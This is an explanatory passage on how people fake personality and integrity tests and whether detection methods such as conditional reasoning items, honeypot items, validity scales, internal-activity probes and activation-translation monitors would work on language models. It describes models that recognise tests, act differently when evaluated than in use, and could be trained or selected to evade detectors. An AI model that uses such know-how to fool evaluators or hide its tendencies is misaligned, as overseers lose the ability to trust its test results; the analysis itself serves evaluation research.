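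Part of the dispute concerns the type of outcome. Some studies recorded only whether a person had done something rare, such as stealing. If a share p of people have done it, a correlation r with the underlying tendency shrinks to

r × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that cuts off the top share p. A correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.35 if half of the people had stolen something, but as only 0.21 if 5% had. James and colleagues' figure includes a correction for this, and since Berry and colleagues call theirs comparable, it presumably does too. Even so, their estimates rose to between 0.24 and 0.26 when they left out studies of rare yes-or-no outcomes. One possible reason is that records of theft show who got caught, which is partly luck, and no formula for rarity corrects for that. But 0.26 is still far below 0.44.

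The two teams also coded some of the studies differently. This explains very little, because Berry and colleagues repeated their analyses with James's coding and got almost the same results.

Ten of the 12 sources behind Berry and colleagues' lower estimate were either unpublished work from the University of Tennessee, where James had his laboratory, or works that James co-wrote, so the estimate did not come from hostile outsiders. The addition of new studies can hardly account for the whole drop. If the original 11 studies supplied 45% of the participants and averaged 0.44 when weighted by size, the remaining studies would have had to average about −0.07. It seems more likely that the highest correlations came from small studies, which count for less in a weighted average.

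The test still has defenders. In *An analysis of the item characteristics of the conditional reasoning test*, DeSimone examined the answers of 5,511 people and concluded that 21 of the 22 items work as intended. *The added value of implicit motives for management research* cites two meta-analyses as evidence that the method has good psychometric qualities. But an item can separate high scorers from low scorers well even if the scores don't predict who will steal. James supervised DeSimone's dissertation, and LeBreton discloses that he co-owns the company that holds the rights to the test. More studies by people with no stake in the method would help.

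### What a faker has to know

The evidence that the disguise prevents faking is stronger. LeBreton and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement issues associated with conditional reasoning tests*, found that scores shifted when they told people what the test was for, but were hard to fake when they didn't. They also found no significant difference between the average scores of students, job applicants and current employees. On ordinary questionnaires, applicants look better than other people.

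When LeBreton and colleagues disclosed the test's purpose, they had people try to look more aggressive, which few applicants would want to do. Wiita and colleagues therefore asked whether people could look less aggressive. They divided 162 students into three groups. One group answered normally, and another answered as if applying for a job they really wanted. The third group got the same job instructions, but the researchers also told them that the test measured aggression. They explained that each item had one hostile answer, one peaceful answer and two illogical ones, and showed them three examples.

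| Group | Average aggression score (out of 22) |
|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 4.90 |
| Faking, test not explained | 4.53 |
| Faking, test explained | 1.29 |

Without the explanation, the fakers' scores were only 0.14 standard deviations below the normal group's. With groups of just over 50 people, the study could have missed a true effect of up to about half a standard deviation. But the same fakers lowered their scores on an openly worded aggression scale by 0.94 standard deviations, so they were clearly trying to fake. With the explanation, the gap on the disguised test grew to about 1.7 standard deviations.

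Schoen, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *IT'S A TRAP!*, separated knowing what the test measures from knowing how its items work, which the explanation had combined. Knowing that the test measured aggression wasn't enough for people to look less aggressive. They also needed training in how the items work. Looking more aggressive was easy, which would matter if a defendant hoped to gain from appearing disturbed.

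Other disguised tests may be easier to fake. Fine and Gottleib-Litvin (2013) built a conditional reasoning test of integrity that predicted outcomes when people answered honestly but lost its validity when they faked. It was also less resistant to faking than they had expected. A test about stealing from an employer may be harder to disguise. The Chinese study's general claim that conditional reasoning tests avoid social desirability effects is therefore too strong.

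### Honeypots

Wiita and colleagues also tried to catch people who had learned how the test works. They added 11 items that look like the others but have only one sensible answer, which sounds harsh. One item describes how armies train soldiers to be violent so that they survive and win. The sensible conclusion is that soldiers in combat must sometimes kill or be killed. The alternative is that soldiers would be more compassionate if nobody had trained them to be violent, which sounds kinder but follows less well from the passage. Someone who looks for the peaceful answer instead of solving the logic problem should pick the alternative. The researchers call these peaceful answers honeypots, after the decoy systems that security experts use to attract hackers.

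Students who didn't know how the test worked chose fewer than two honeypots on average, whether or not they were faking, while those who knew chose about seven. In a second study, 40 business students took the test normally, then tried to fake it a week later after hearing how it worked. Of the 31 who lowered their aggression scores by at least two points, 25 chose six or more honeypots, which flagged them as fakers. So did four of the other nine. Among 190 people across the studies who hadn't heard the explanation, only three chose that many.

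These rates are much better than those of ordinary validity scales. If a quarter of applicants had learned to fake the test, about 6% of the people flagged would be honest, compared with 33% in the earlier example. If only 1% had learned to fake it, about two thirds of those flagged would still be honest. The honeypot figures also come from students who had instructions to fake and didn't know about the trap.

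Wiita and colleagues then checked whether faking made the scores worse at predicting behaviour. Among students who took the test normally, aggression scores correlated at 0.36 with breaking the rules in campus sports or lying about having played. Among those told how to fake, the correlation was 0.12. With the groups combined and everyone flagged by the honeypots removed, it was 0.32. The pattern is encouraging, but the study had 71 students, only about eight of whom had misbehaved, and the difference between 0.36 and 0.12 was not statistically significant. With about 36 people in the normal group, the 95% confidence interval for 0.36 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.62. A few studies this small could easily produce an average as high as James's.

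### Would the disguise work on a language model?

A search found no studies that gave conditional reasoning tests to language models, so any answer must be inferred from other evidence. The method works only if respondents don't know what the test is for and the bias shapes their reasoning without their noticing.

A language model may well know what the test is for. McNiel's thesis, with the sample item and an explanation of its answers, is in a public repository, and the journal articles describe the structure of the items in detail. Developers train models on public text that probably includes some of this material. A model that has read about a test won't necessarily recognise one, but an explanation and three examples were enough for most of the business students. Evaluators could write new items that no model has seen, but unless they also changed the design, each item would still have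 one hostile answer, one peaceful answer and two absurd ones.

A model might also choose the peaceful answers without recognising what the test measures, simply because its training taught it to favour whatever sounds kind. Researchers could then learn little from its low aggression score about how it reasons when it has a task to finish. The honeypots could also wrongly identify such a model as faking, since it would pick them for their gentle wording. Researchers would need to know how often ordinary models choose honeypots before they could treat the choice as a sign of faking.

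It is even less clear whether a bias can work without a model noticing it. The nearest evidence comes from tests of implicit social bias, which look for stereotyped associations that a model doesn't state openly. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason step by step before answering reduced this bias by up to 91%, depending on the type of model and the subject of the stereotype. Perhaps reasoning lets a model notice an association and correct it. If so, a disguised test might work only on models that answer immediately, and its results would not apply to the same models when they reason.

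Association tests look for quick, automatic links, whereas justification mechanisms operate through reasoning, so more reasoning could give a biased assumption more room to influence the conclusion. The Claude Mythos 5 incident looks somewhat like this, since Anthropic came to see the model's belief that it was in a simulation as partly a convenient conclusion. "None of this is real" would then have served as a justification, much as "they deserve it" does for an aggressive person. The resemblance doesn't show that the model had a hidden motive or failed to notice its own bias. Establishing either might require readings of its internal activity.

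Evaluators could build a version for models around such assumptions. An item might describe an AI agent that finds a stranger's password while working on a task, and ask which conclusion follows best. One logical answer would assume the system is probably a simulation, and another would assume it may belong to someone. The evaluators would then have to check whether models that choose the convenient assumption also act more recklessly when given real tools in a secure environment. They would need to do this separately for each motive they wanted to measure. *Conditional Reasoning as a Theoretical Perspective on Personality* (2025) notes that even for people, researchers have developed only a limited number of these tests.

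## Does a language model have an honest answer to recover?

Language models have some stable habits, but their answers to personality questionnaires reveal little about those habits, even when the models have no reason to fake. The answers depend heavily on how the items are worded and barely predict what the models do in other tasks. Every remedy for faking depends on the respondent having a stable attribute that honest answers would show. It is reasonable to assume this of a job applicant, and researchers can check by retesting the applicant when no job is at stake. Removing the faking from a language model's answers may still leave none that are accurate.

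### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

The first doubts were about whether models answer consistently. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Contreras (2026) reports in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that Gupta and colleagues found scores changed when they paraphrased the items or reordered the answer options. *CAPE* (2025) found that changing the order of the questions shifted the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but not those of two GPT models.

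Newer models still have the problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They split each respondent's answers into a trait and a bias towards one end of the scale. Let F be the average answer to items that count towards a trait, such as "I always finish what I start", and R the average answer to items that count against it, such as "I often leave jobs half done". On a scale with midpoint m,

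trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A person whose average answer is 4.5 on normally scored items and 1.5 on reverse-scored items has a trait score of 4.5 and no bias. A model whose average answer is 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. This model would score 4 for conscientiousness on a questionnaire with only normally scored items, and 2 on one with only reverse-scored items.

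The trait pushes F and R in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If the two are independent, with variances σ²(trait) and σ²(bias), the correlation between F and R across respondents is

ρ = (σ²(bias) − σ²(trait)) / (σ²(bias) + σ²(trait))

and the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. Among people, ρ ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits, so bias explained 9 to 16% of the differences. Among models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and bias explained 81 to 90%.

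This bias isn't faking. A model faking conscientiousness would agree with items that describe conscientious behaviour and reject items that describe the opposite, but some models lean towards high numbers on both and others towards low ones. The 81 to 90% also describes differences between models, which would be small if developers had trained every model towards the same character. But the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint, so any character they shared was not very distinctive.

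More capable models do better. The ten commercial models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

A bias of this kind can also make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

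On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation (r) of 0.61. Eight items with that average r give an alpha of 0.93, which most psychologists would call excellent. If four of the eight were reversed and only bias drove the answers, the 12 pairs worded in the same direction would still correlate at 0.61, but after reverse scoring the 16 mixed pairs would correlate at −0.61, and the average would fall to −0.09. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average r for models, compared with −0.41 for people.

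### From answers to behaviour

The evidence for taking the scores seriously comes mostly from comparing one set of answers with another. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*) checked criterion validity against other questionnaires, for example by comparing scores for extraversion and positive emotion. Vasiliuk and colleagues call the MMPI valid for language models because prompts meant to raise or lower a scale did so 95 to 100% of the time in large models. That result, like the recovery of assigned personas from forced-choice answers, shows only that a model can give answers that match a description.

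Matching a description is also less of an achievement than it looks. For *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees whose true answers the researchers knew. The models got the direction of most relationships right. But prediction formulas fitted to the simulated answers did worse on real employees than guessing the average (a mean R² of −0.14), while formulas fitted to real answers reached 0.28.

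*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-descriptions of 12 models with their behaviour. The tasks included a card game that rewards and punishes risk, a test of stereotyped associations, and moral dilemmas in which a user contradicts the model's first answer. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, more than the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would give. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had weak, inconsistent effects on its sycophancy, or readiness to give way to the user.

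The Big Five may be a poor test, since their correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. Several of the same researchers addressed this problem in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the exact behaviour that the next task would measure. They tested each model in about 54 conditions, which differed in system prompt, sampling settings and question version, and correlated answers with behaviour across those conditions.

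| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the pooled correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.40 across all the questions about the first three behaviours, which is within the usual range for people. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. In separate conversations, which are more like real use, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link overall. In the last row, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased associations, an odd but stable result.

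These correlations would miss a perfectly stable tendency, because a model that was equally sycophantic in all 54 conditions would have no variation to correlate. But that can't fully explain the sycophancy results. Qwen 235B's sycophancy in the shared conversation correlated at −0.96 with its sycophancy in the separate one, so conditions that made it more sycophantic in one setting tended to make it less so in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues think the questions themselves prime the behaviour, since a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. If so, the model had no fixed level of sycophancy to report honestly.

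Two other studies used material closer to everyday use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular traits and values, and measured how probable each reply was under eight open models. Two Big Five questionnaires largely agreed on the order of a model's traits (an average correlation of 0.77), but they agreed much less with the order implied by the replies (0.26 and 0.11). The correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 and are unreliable because each compares the order of only five traits. In people, however, questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with. When the researchers reworded the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent, so some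 of the apparent consistency seems to come from recognising what an item measures.

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested language models for authoritarianism, meaning submission to authority, support for aggression that authorities approve, and attachment to convention. They compared the models' scores on three kinds of test with their answers to realistic requests, such as writing a policy statement about a country's politics. The table shows the correlations across 14 models.

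| Test | Median correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement ratings on 15 questionnaires | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| The same statements, answered in free text | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Choosing how to act in a described situation | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The intervals are wide enough that the ratings could still be moderately predictive. In the realistic task, between about 1% and 8% of responses were authoritarian, which leaves little variation between models to predict. The advantage of free text may also come partly from the scoring. Versions of Gemma 4 helped judge both the free-text answers and the realistic ones, so an error common to both judgements would raise the correlation.

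### Questions written for models

Some of these failures could come from the questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues point out that an item like "I like to go to parties" assumes the respondent has a body and a social life. TRAIT, the benchmark behind the Dark Triad experiment, avoids some of this by asking what to do in a concrete situation. Popa and colleagues describe it as a set of 8,000 items, built from human questionnaires and a large collection of everyday knowledge, with strong content and internal validity, meaning that the items cover the intended traits and the answers are consistent with one another. The result for described situations in *AuAu* gives the format some support, but neither kind of validity establishes that a model which picks the considerate option is considerate with users.

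Contreras ran the most direct test of this idea, using 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing borderline requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-text responses from the same models. Three AI judges rated all of the responses, and 151 people rated a sample.

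The human and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved (average correlation 0.51), so the models differed in ways that observers could see. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The items and the ratings were supposed to describe the same behaviour, so a weak correlation is more surprising here than between a human questionnaire and job performance, where it is normal. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

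Changing the question format didn't make the answers more reliable. Some items gave a scenario with four options, much as TRAIT does, and the ranking of models they produced was unrelated to the ranking from direct statements (a correlation of −0.07). On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges could conclude that it works.

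The question of how cautious a model is seems to have a correct answer, because observers see consistent differences in caution between models. The models don't give that answer, and faking may be the reason. But a model may also lack accurate information about its own habits, which a correction for faking can't supply.

### What would count as low stakes?

People give an honest baseline when they know the result has no consequences for them. A researcher can tell a model that its result has no consequences, as Popa and colleagues did in their neutral condition, but that statement is part of the prompt and may change the answer. It may also be false, since developers use test results to decide how to train and release their models. Salecha and colleagues removed every sign of a test by asking GPT-4 one question at a time, but this risks collecting noncommittal answers instead of honest ones.

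Another candidate for the honest answer is the one given by the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to be a helpful assistant. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their trained versions. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and usually gave more consistent answers. The later training changes how a model behaves as well as how it describes itself, so it is better to think of the two versions as different respondents than as one respondent answering candidly and then faking.

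Behaviour in deployment is more useful, because it is what evaluators want to predict. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use the evaluation differential, and they prove that an average over the two settings can't reveal it. A model that misbehaves in every ordinary conversation and never in a test has the same average, 50%, as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

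However, evaluators can't always compare a test result with behaviour in deployment. Some tasks exist only as tests, including many scenarios staged to provoke bad behaviour. Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. If evaluators check 30,000 independent conversations and find no incident, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 10,000. Deployment has stakes too, because users reward pleasing answers and the developer may be monitoring. A gap between test and deployment therefore shows that the test result doesn't carry over, but not that the behaviour in deployment is more genuine.

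Ability is easier to determine than personality. When Llama-3-8B scored lower after being told to underperform, its earlier, higher score was the better guide to what it could do, because a model can't get thousands of answers right by pretending. There is no similar rule for deciding which of two conscientiousness scores to believe.

### Reading internal states

Researchers can record a language model's internal activity as it answers, in more detail than they can record a job applicant's. If a model represented one answer internally but gave another, the recording might reveal the answer it didn't give.

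In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) looked for such a gap in Gemma 4 12B, an open model. They gave it a story about a doctor, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and had it rate Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. Models rate a whistleblower more charitably than people do, and Wu and Shi wanted to know whether the model recognised malice but left it out of its ratings.

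They began with 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They used the model's internal activity on these texts to train a linear probe for each motive. Each probe is a weighted sum of internal values that rises when its motive is present. They applied the probes just before the model gave its rating, then put the probe reading and the rating on a common scale, with 1 for texts that state the motive and 0 for texts that state its opposite. The table shows the results for texts in which Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic or to the authorities.

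| Motive | Clinic: probe | Clinic: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The model reported much more duty and concern for others than the probes measured. The differences for the two malevolent motives were not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that the model was suppressing them. The probe for intent to harm read slightly higher than the rating both times, so a small amount of suppression is possible, but a larger amount would probably have shown up. When the text stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the probe reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating rose too.

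Although the excess of virtue looks like socially desirable responding, the experiment can't show whether Gemma overstates its own virtues, because the model was rating a third person. It was also answering as simulated survey participants, each with an assigned age, gender and student status. Wu and Shi add that a low reading means only that the probe detected no signal in the one direction it measures, and they could examine only one model this way.

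Repeating the experiment with self-descriptions would be harder. Wu and Shi could calibrate their probes because they had written the motives into the texts. To calibrate a probe for a model's own conscientiousness, researchers would need cases where they already knew how conscientious the model was. They could get these by observing its behaviour or by training models to have known habits, but not from the model's self-report.

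A less restricted method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and it is the one that revealed that Claude models had recognized tests without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but those descriptions can still be false, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

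Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team expects to need them more because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

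## What happens when respondents know how the test detects faking?

People who know how a test detects faking are harder to catch, but many are still caught. When researchers coached people on the validity scales of the MMPI-2, one scale lost 40% of its power to separate people faking an illness from honest respondents. Test publishers then change their tests, and respondents learn about the changes. Language models could adapt faster than job applicants, because training can adjust them to a test directly. But assessors can also put models through experiments that no applicant would tolerate.

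### What keeps a signal honest

In *Personnel Selection as a Signaling Game*, Bangerter, Roulin and König (2012) describe this contest using a theory from biology and economics. The main players are employers, who want to know how able and committed an applicant is, and applicants, who want to look able and committed whether or not they are. Employers therefore look for signals, which are things they can observe that correlate with qualities they can't.

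The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when employers can trust such a signal, using education as the example. Suppose that employers pay graduates an extra 30,000 over their first years of work. A degree costs an able student 20,000 in fees, time and effort, and a weaker student 40,000. The able student gains 10,000 by getting the degree and the weaker one would lose 10,000, so only able students get degrees and employers are right to pay them more. If B is the benefit of sending the signal and c is its cost, the signal separates the two groups when

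c(able) < B < c(weak)

If the cost of a degree halved for everyone, both students would gain from getting one, and having one would no longer show who was able. The signal has to cost weak applicants more than able ones, so a high price for everyone isn't enough. Other signals, such as a high score on an ability test, are reliable because people can't produce them at will. Bangerter and colleagues add that both kinds of signal need a penalty for cheating, such as the risk that a background check exposes a bought degree.

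Ticking "strongly agree" costs a careless applicant no more effort than a conscientious one. A careless applicant therefore has a reason to be honest only if

B < pL + m

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss if that happens, and m is whatever else lying costs, such as a bad conscience. Validity scales are an attempt to raise p, and coaching on those scales lowers it again.

Bangerter and colleagues call the result an arms race, and they expect applicants to stay ahead of employers because applicants have more at stake. They borrow a comparison from biology, in which applicants are like a rabbit running for its life from a fox that only stands to miss its dinner. When there are more jobs than qualified applicants, the pressure to adapt falls on employers instead.

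The theory predicts that a test will lose validity as it becomes easier to fake. Bangerter and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which integrity tests, assessment centres and work samples all became worse at predicting performance over time. But they class work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, as hard to fake, so faking is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Coaching on the validity scales

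Coaching people on how a test is scored has a different effect from coaching them on how it detects faking. When König and Jansen explained the scoring to participants, the share with a perfect conscientiousness score rose from 2.1% to 12.9%. Knowing the scoring can make fakers bolder and easier to spot. In Zickar and Drasgow's Army experiment, the IRT index detected about twice as many coached fakers as uncoached ones.

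Respondents who know how a test detects faking are harder to catch. Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, offered students incentives to hide psychological problems on the MMPI-2. Some students were told nothing about the validity scales, some got general information and others got details. The scales distinguished the uninformed fakers from students who took the test normally, but were much less effective at detecting fakers in both informed groups. One supplementary scale lost less accuracy. People coached on employment tests can likewise make a better impression without claiming many unlikely virtues.

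Even general information about the validity scales made them less effective at detecting faking. The traditional warning gives applicants such information, because it tells them that some questions are there to catch fakers. An employer that uses both warnings and validity scales may therefore get less faking but find the faking that remains harder to detect.

In *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*, some participants got both simple rules for answering and advice about validity scales. The experiment found strong evidence that this coaching works on an overt integrity test, which asks openly about honesty. But either kind of advice could have raised scores.

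In *Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF*, Bolinger (2009) had students take the test normally and then, a week later, take it again after being coached, this time hiding problems. The Lie and Defensiveness scales still distinguished the two sets of answers. This is consistent with the 1995 result, because a weakened scale can still distinguish two groups on average. The study had no uncoached group of fakers, so it can't show how much the coaching helped.

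There is more evidence on people who fake an illness. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis of 99 studies with 19,536 people. Coaching fakers on the symptoms of a disorder didn't help them avoid detection, but coaching them on the validity scales did. Validity-scale coaching cut the effect size by 40% for the F scale and by about 10% for Fp, the scale of problems that even psychiatric patients rarely report. The table shows the uncoached effects calculated from these figures. It also shows estimates of how many fakers each scale would catch with a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of honest respondents, assuming scores follow normal curves with equal spread.

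| Scale | Effect, uncoached | Effect, coached | Caught, uncoached | Caught, coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.98 | 1.19 | 76% | 46% |
| Fp | 1.43 | 1.29 | 56% | 50% |

F detects uncoached fakers better than Fp does, but Fp is slightly better at detecting fakers who know about the scales. This may be because avoiding a high Fp score requires knowing what real patients rarely say, and a general explanation of the scales doesn't include that. A psychologist who chose a scale by its results with uncoached fakers would therefore pick the slightly worse one for coached fakers.

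Outside the laboratory, people coach each other. NeoAcademic reports that up to 6% of applicants at the American retailer described earlier gave only extreme answers. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* found that employees who failed and retook the test did this more often the second time, and their scores rose substantially. Hogan and colleagues had found little change among rejected applicants who reapplied. The retailer's employees seem to have heard a tip about how to answer, which may explain the difference.

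### How test publishers respond

According to Bangerter and colleagues, many popular personality tests have leaked, and people can look up the desirable answers. Organised groups also take ability tests to memorise the questions and sell them. Publishers of these tests search the internet for stolen questions and analyse answers for signs that a question has leaked.

New items protect an ability test because a memorised answer doesn't solve a new problem. They protect a personality questionnaire much less, since an applicant can usually see which answer to a new statement looks good. Keeping the scoring key secret offers little protection for the same reason. Secrecy is more useful when the best answer isn't obvious, as in a conditional reasoning test, but a single published explanation of how the test is scored can remove that protection.

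Supervision is effective against outside help. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) point out in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* that before chatbots, someone who wanted to cheat on an ability test at home had to find a clever and willing friend. A language model removes that need. In their study, GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on a verbal test that employers use, so a high score on such a test had become easy to fake at home. GPT-4 did very badly on number series, a weakness of models at that time.

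Hogrefe recommends supervised testing as the best protection against this kind of help. Where that isn't possible, it suggests time limits, software that blocks copying, and records of response times and browser tab switching. It concedes that supervision doesn't stop ordinary faking, because an applicant can exaggerate without any help.

Hogrefe also suggests using personality tests only to reject the lowest 10 to 20% of applicants, since fakers do most damage at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example, a quarter of applicants add one standard deviation to their scores. If the employer rejects the lowest 15%, then for every 100 applicants, about three honest ones lose their place to a faker, compared with about four if it hires only the top 10%. Those fakers make up 3.5% of the people hired instead of 39%, so the change helps the employer much more than it helps honest applicants.

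### Assumptions that fit people better than models

Signalling theory doesn't require intent. Bangerter and colleagues describe gazelles that leap into the air when they see a predator. The leap wastes energy that a weak gazelle can't spare, so it shows which animals aren't worth chasing. Natural selection can produce this behaviour without any plan. Training could shape a language model in a similar way. If a developer keeps the versions that do best on a test, behaviour that passes the test will spread whether or not any model has a motive to fake.

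The tools for detecting human faking rely on assumptions that are roughly true of applicants but doubtful for models.

| Assumption | Job applicants | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent respondents | Thousands, most of whom answer alone | A few hundred, many of them related |
| Limited ability to fake | Much the same from year to year | Rises with newer models |
| Limited knowledge of the test | Many misunderstand the scoring | Training text may explain the method |
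| No training on the test | Some coaching or practice | Training can reward good results directly |

Several detection tools depend on fakers making mistakes, such as claiming to know an invented term or exaggerating unevenly. Human skill at faking hardly changes from one year to the next, but newer AI models may make fewer of these mistakes, so a cut-off based on last year's models may miss faking in this year's.

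Outsiders usually can't check what a model knows about a test. Hickman and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data in full, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has seen a published exam's questions. Evaluators can write new questions, but the research on how detection works is still public.

Training on the test is the largest difference. An applicant may read a book of advice, but a developer can adjust a model many thousands of times. Even a developer that never trains on the test can weaken it by using it to choose between versions. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of versions that distort their answers, and that the developer discards each flagged version and tries another. If 20 versions distort their answers in unrelated ways, the chance that at least one passes is

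1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The developer may believe it has solved the problem when it has only selected a version that the detector misses. But unlike an employer, a developer controls how the respondent prepares. It can keep a test out of training and out of decisions about which version to keep, so that the test doesn't become part of an arms race.

### Copies and relatives

Psychologists need independent answers from many people to calibrate a test. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, 36 came from one developer, Alibaba. Models from one family share much of their design and training data. Different companies also train their models on much of the same public text, and some train them on other models' answers.

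Relatives add less information than strangers do. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, they contain about as much information about the average model as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 192 models in 12 families of 16 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 23. The real correlations are unknown and differ between items, but a count of models clearly overstates the evidence.

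Estimates from so few models can be very unreliable. In their study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into random halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%. That figure may still be too high, because a random split puts models from the same family in both halves.

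Related models still differ, however. Among 134 models with complete data, even the most similar pair gave different results on 284 of about 5,000 items.

Shared training can also distort the norm, however many models the norm is based on. If many models learned the same distortion from the same data, an honest model might look like the odd one out. People can share a distortion too, but the tip at the retailer spread gradually. When a developer updates a model, every copy it serves can change at once.

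### What assessors can do with a model

Assessors of AI systems also have an advantage over employers because they can repeat a test as often as their budget allows. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of runs under one condition and 7% under another. An assessor needs about 2,200 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Running a model that many times is routine, but no applicant could take a test that often. However, repetition reduces only chance error, so it won't reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

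A model normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, provided the assessor turns off any feature that carries information over. This avoids the order effects that complicate studies of people who take the same test twice. But a model that distorts its answers won't necessarily contradict itself across runs, because it may distort them in the same way each time.

Assessors can also assign conditions at random without treating anyone unfairly, which König and Jansen couldn't have done with real applicants. If an assessor changes one sentence of a prompt and keeps everything else fixed, any reliable difference in the responses must come from that change.

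Finally, assessors can store all of a model's answers and compare the answers of later versions with them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could tell the two models apart in 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among their 134 models using 40-item tests. The models in the remaining 41 pairs had similar scores but typically differed on more than 1,000 individual items.

### Prompted and trained test cases

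To test a detector, researchers need cases in which they know a model is distorting its answers. The easiest way to get them is to put an instruction in the prompt, as in the HarmBench experiment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that success with such cases doesn't show that a detector would catch a model trained to evade it.

A prompted model has had no chance to learn from the detector, much like the uninformed students in the 1995 experiment, on whom the validity scales also worked well. But training can reward whatever gets past a check, so the distortion that remains may be the kind the check is worst at detecting.

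The researchers can also remove the instruction from the prompt and run the same model again to get undistorted answers for comparison. The check against past scores depended on having such answers. If training had built the distortion into the model, removing the instruction would change nothing, and the stored answers might be distorted too.

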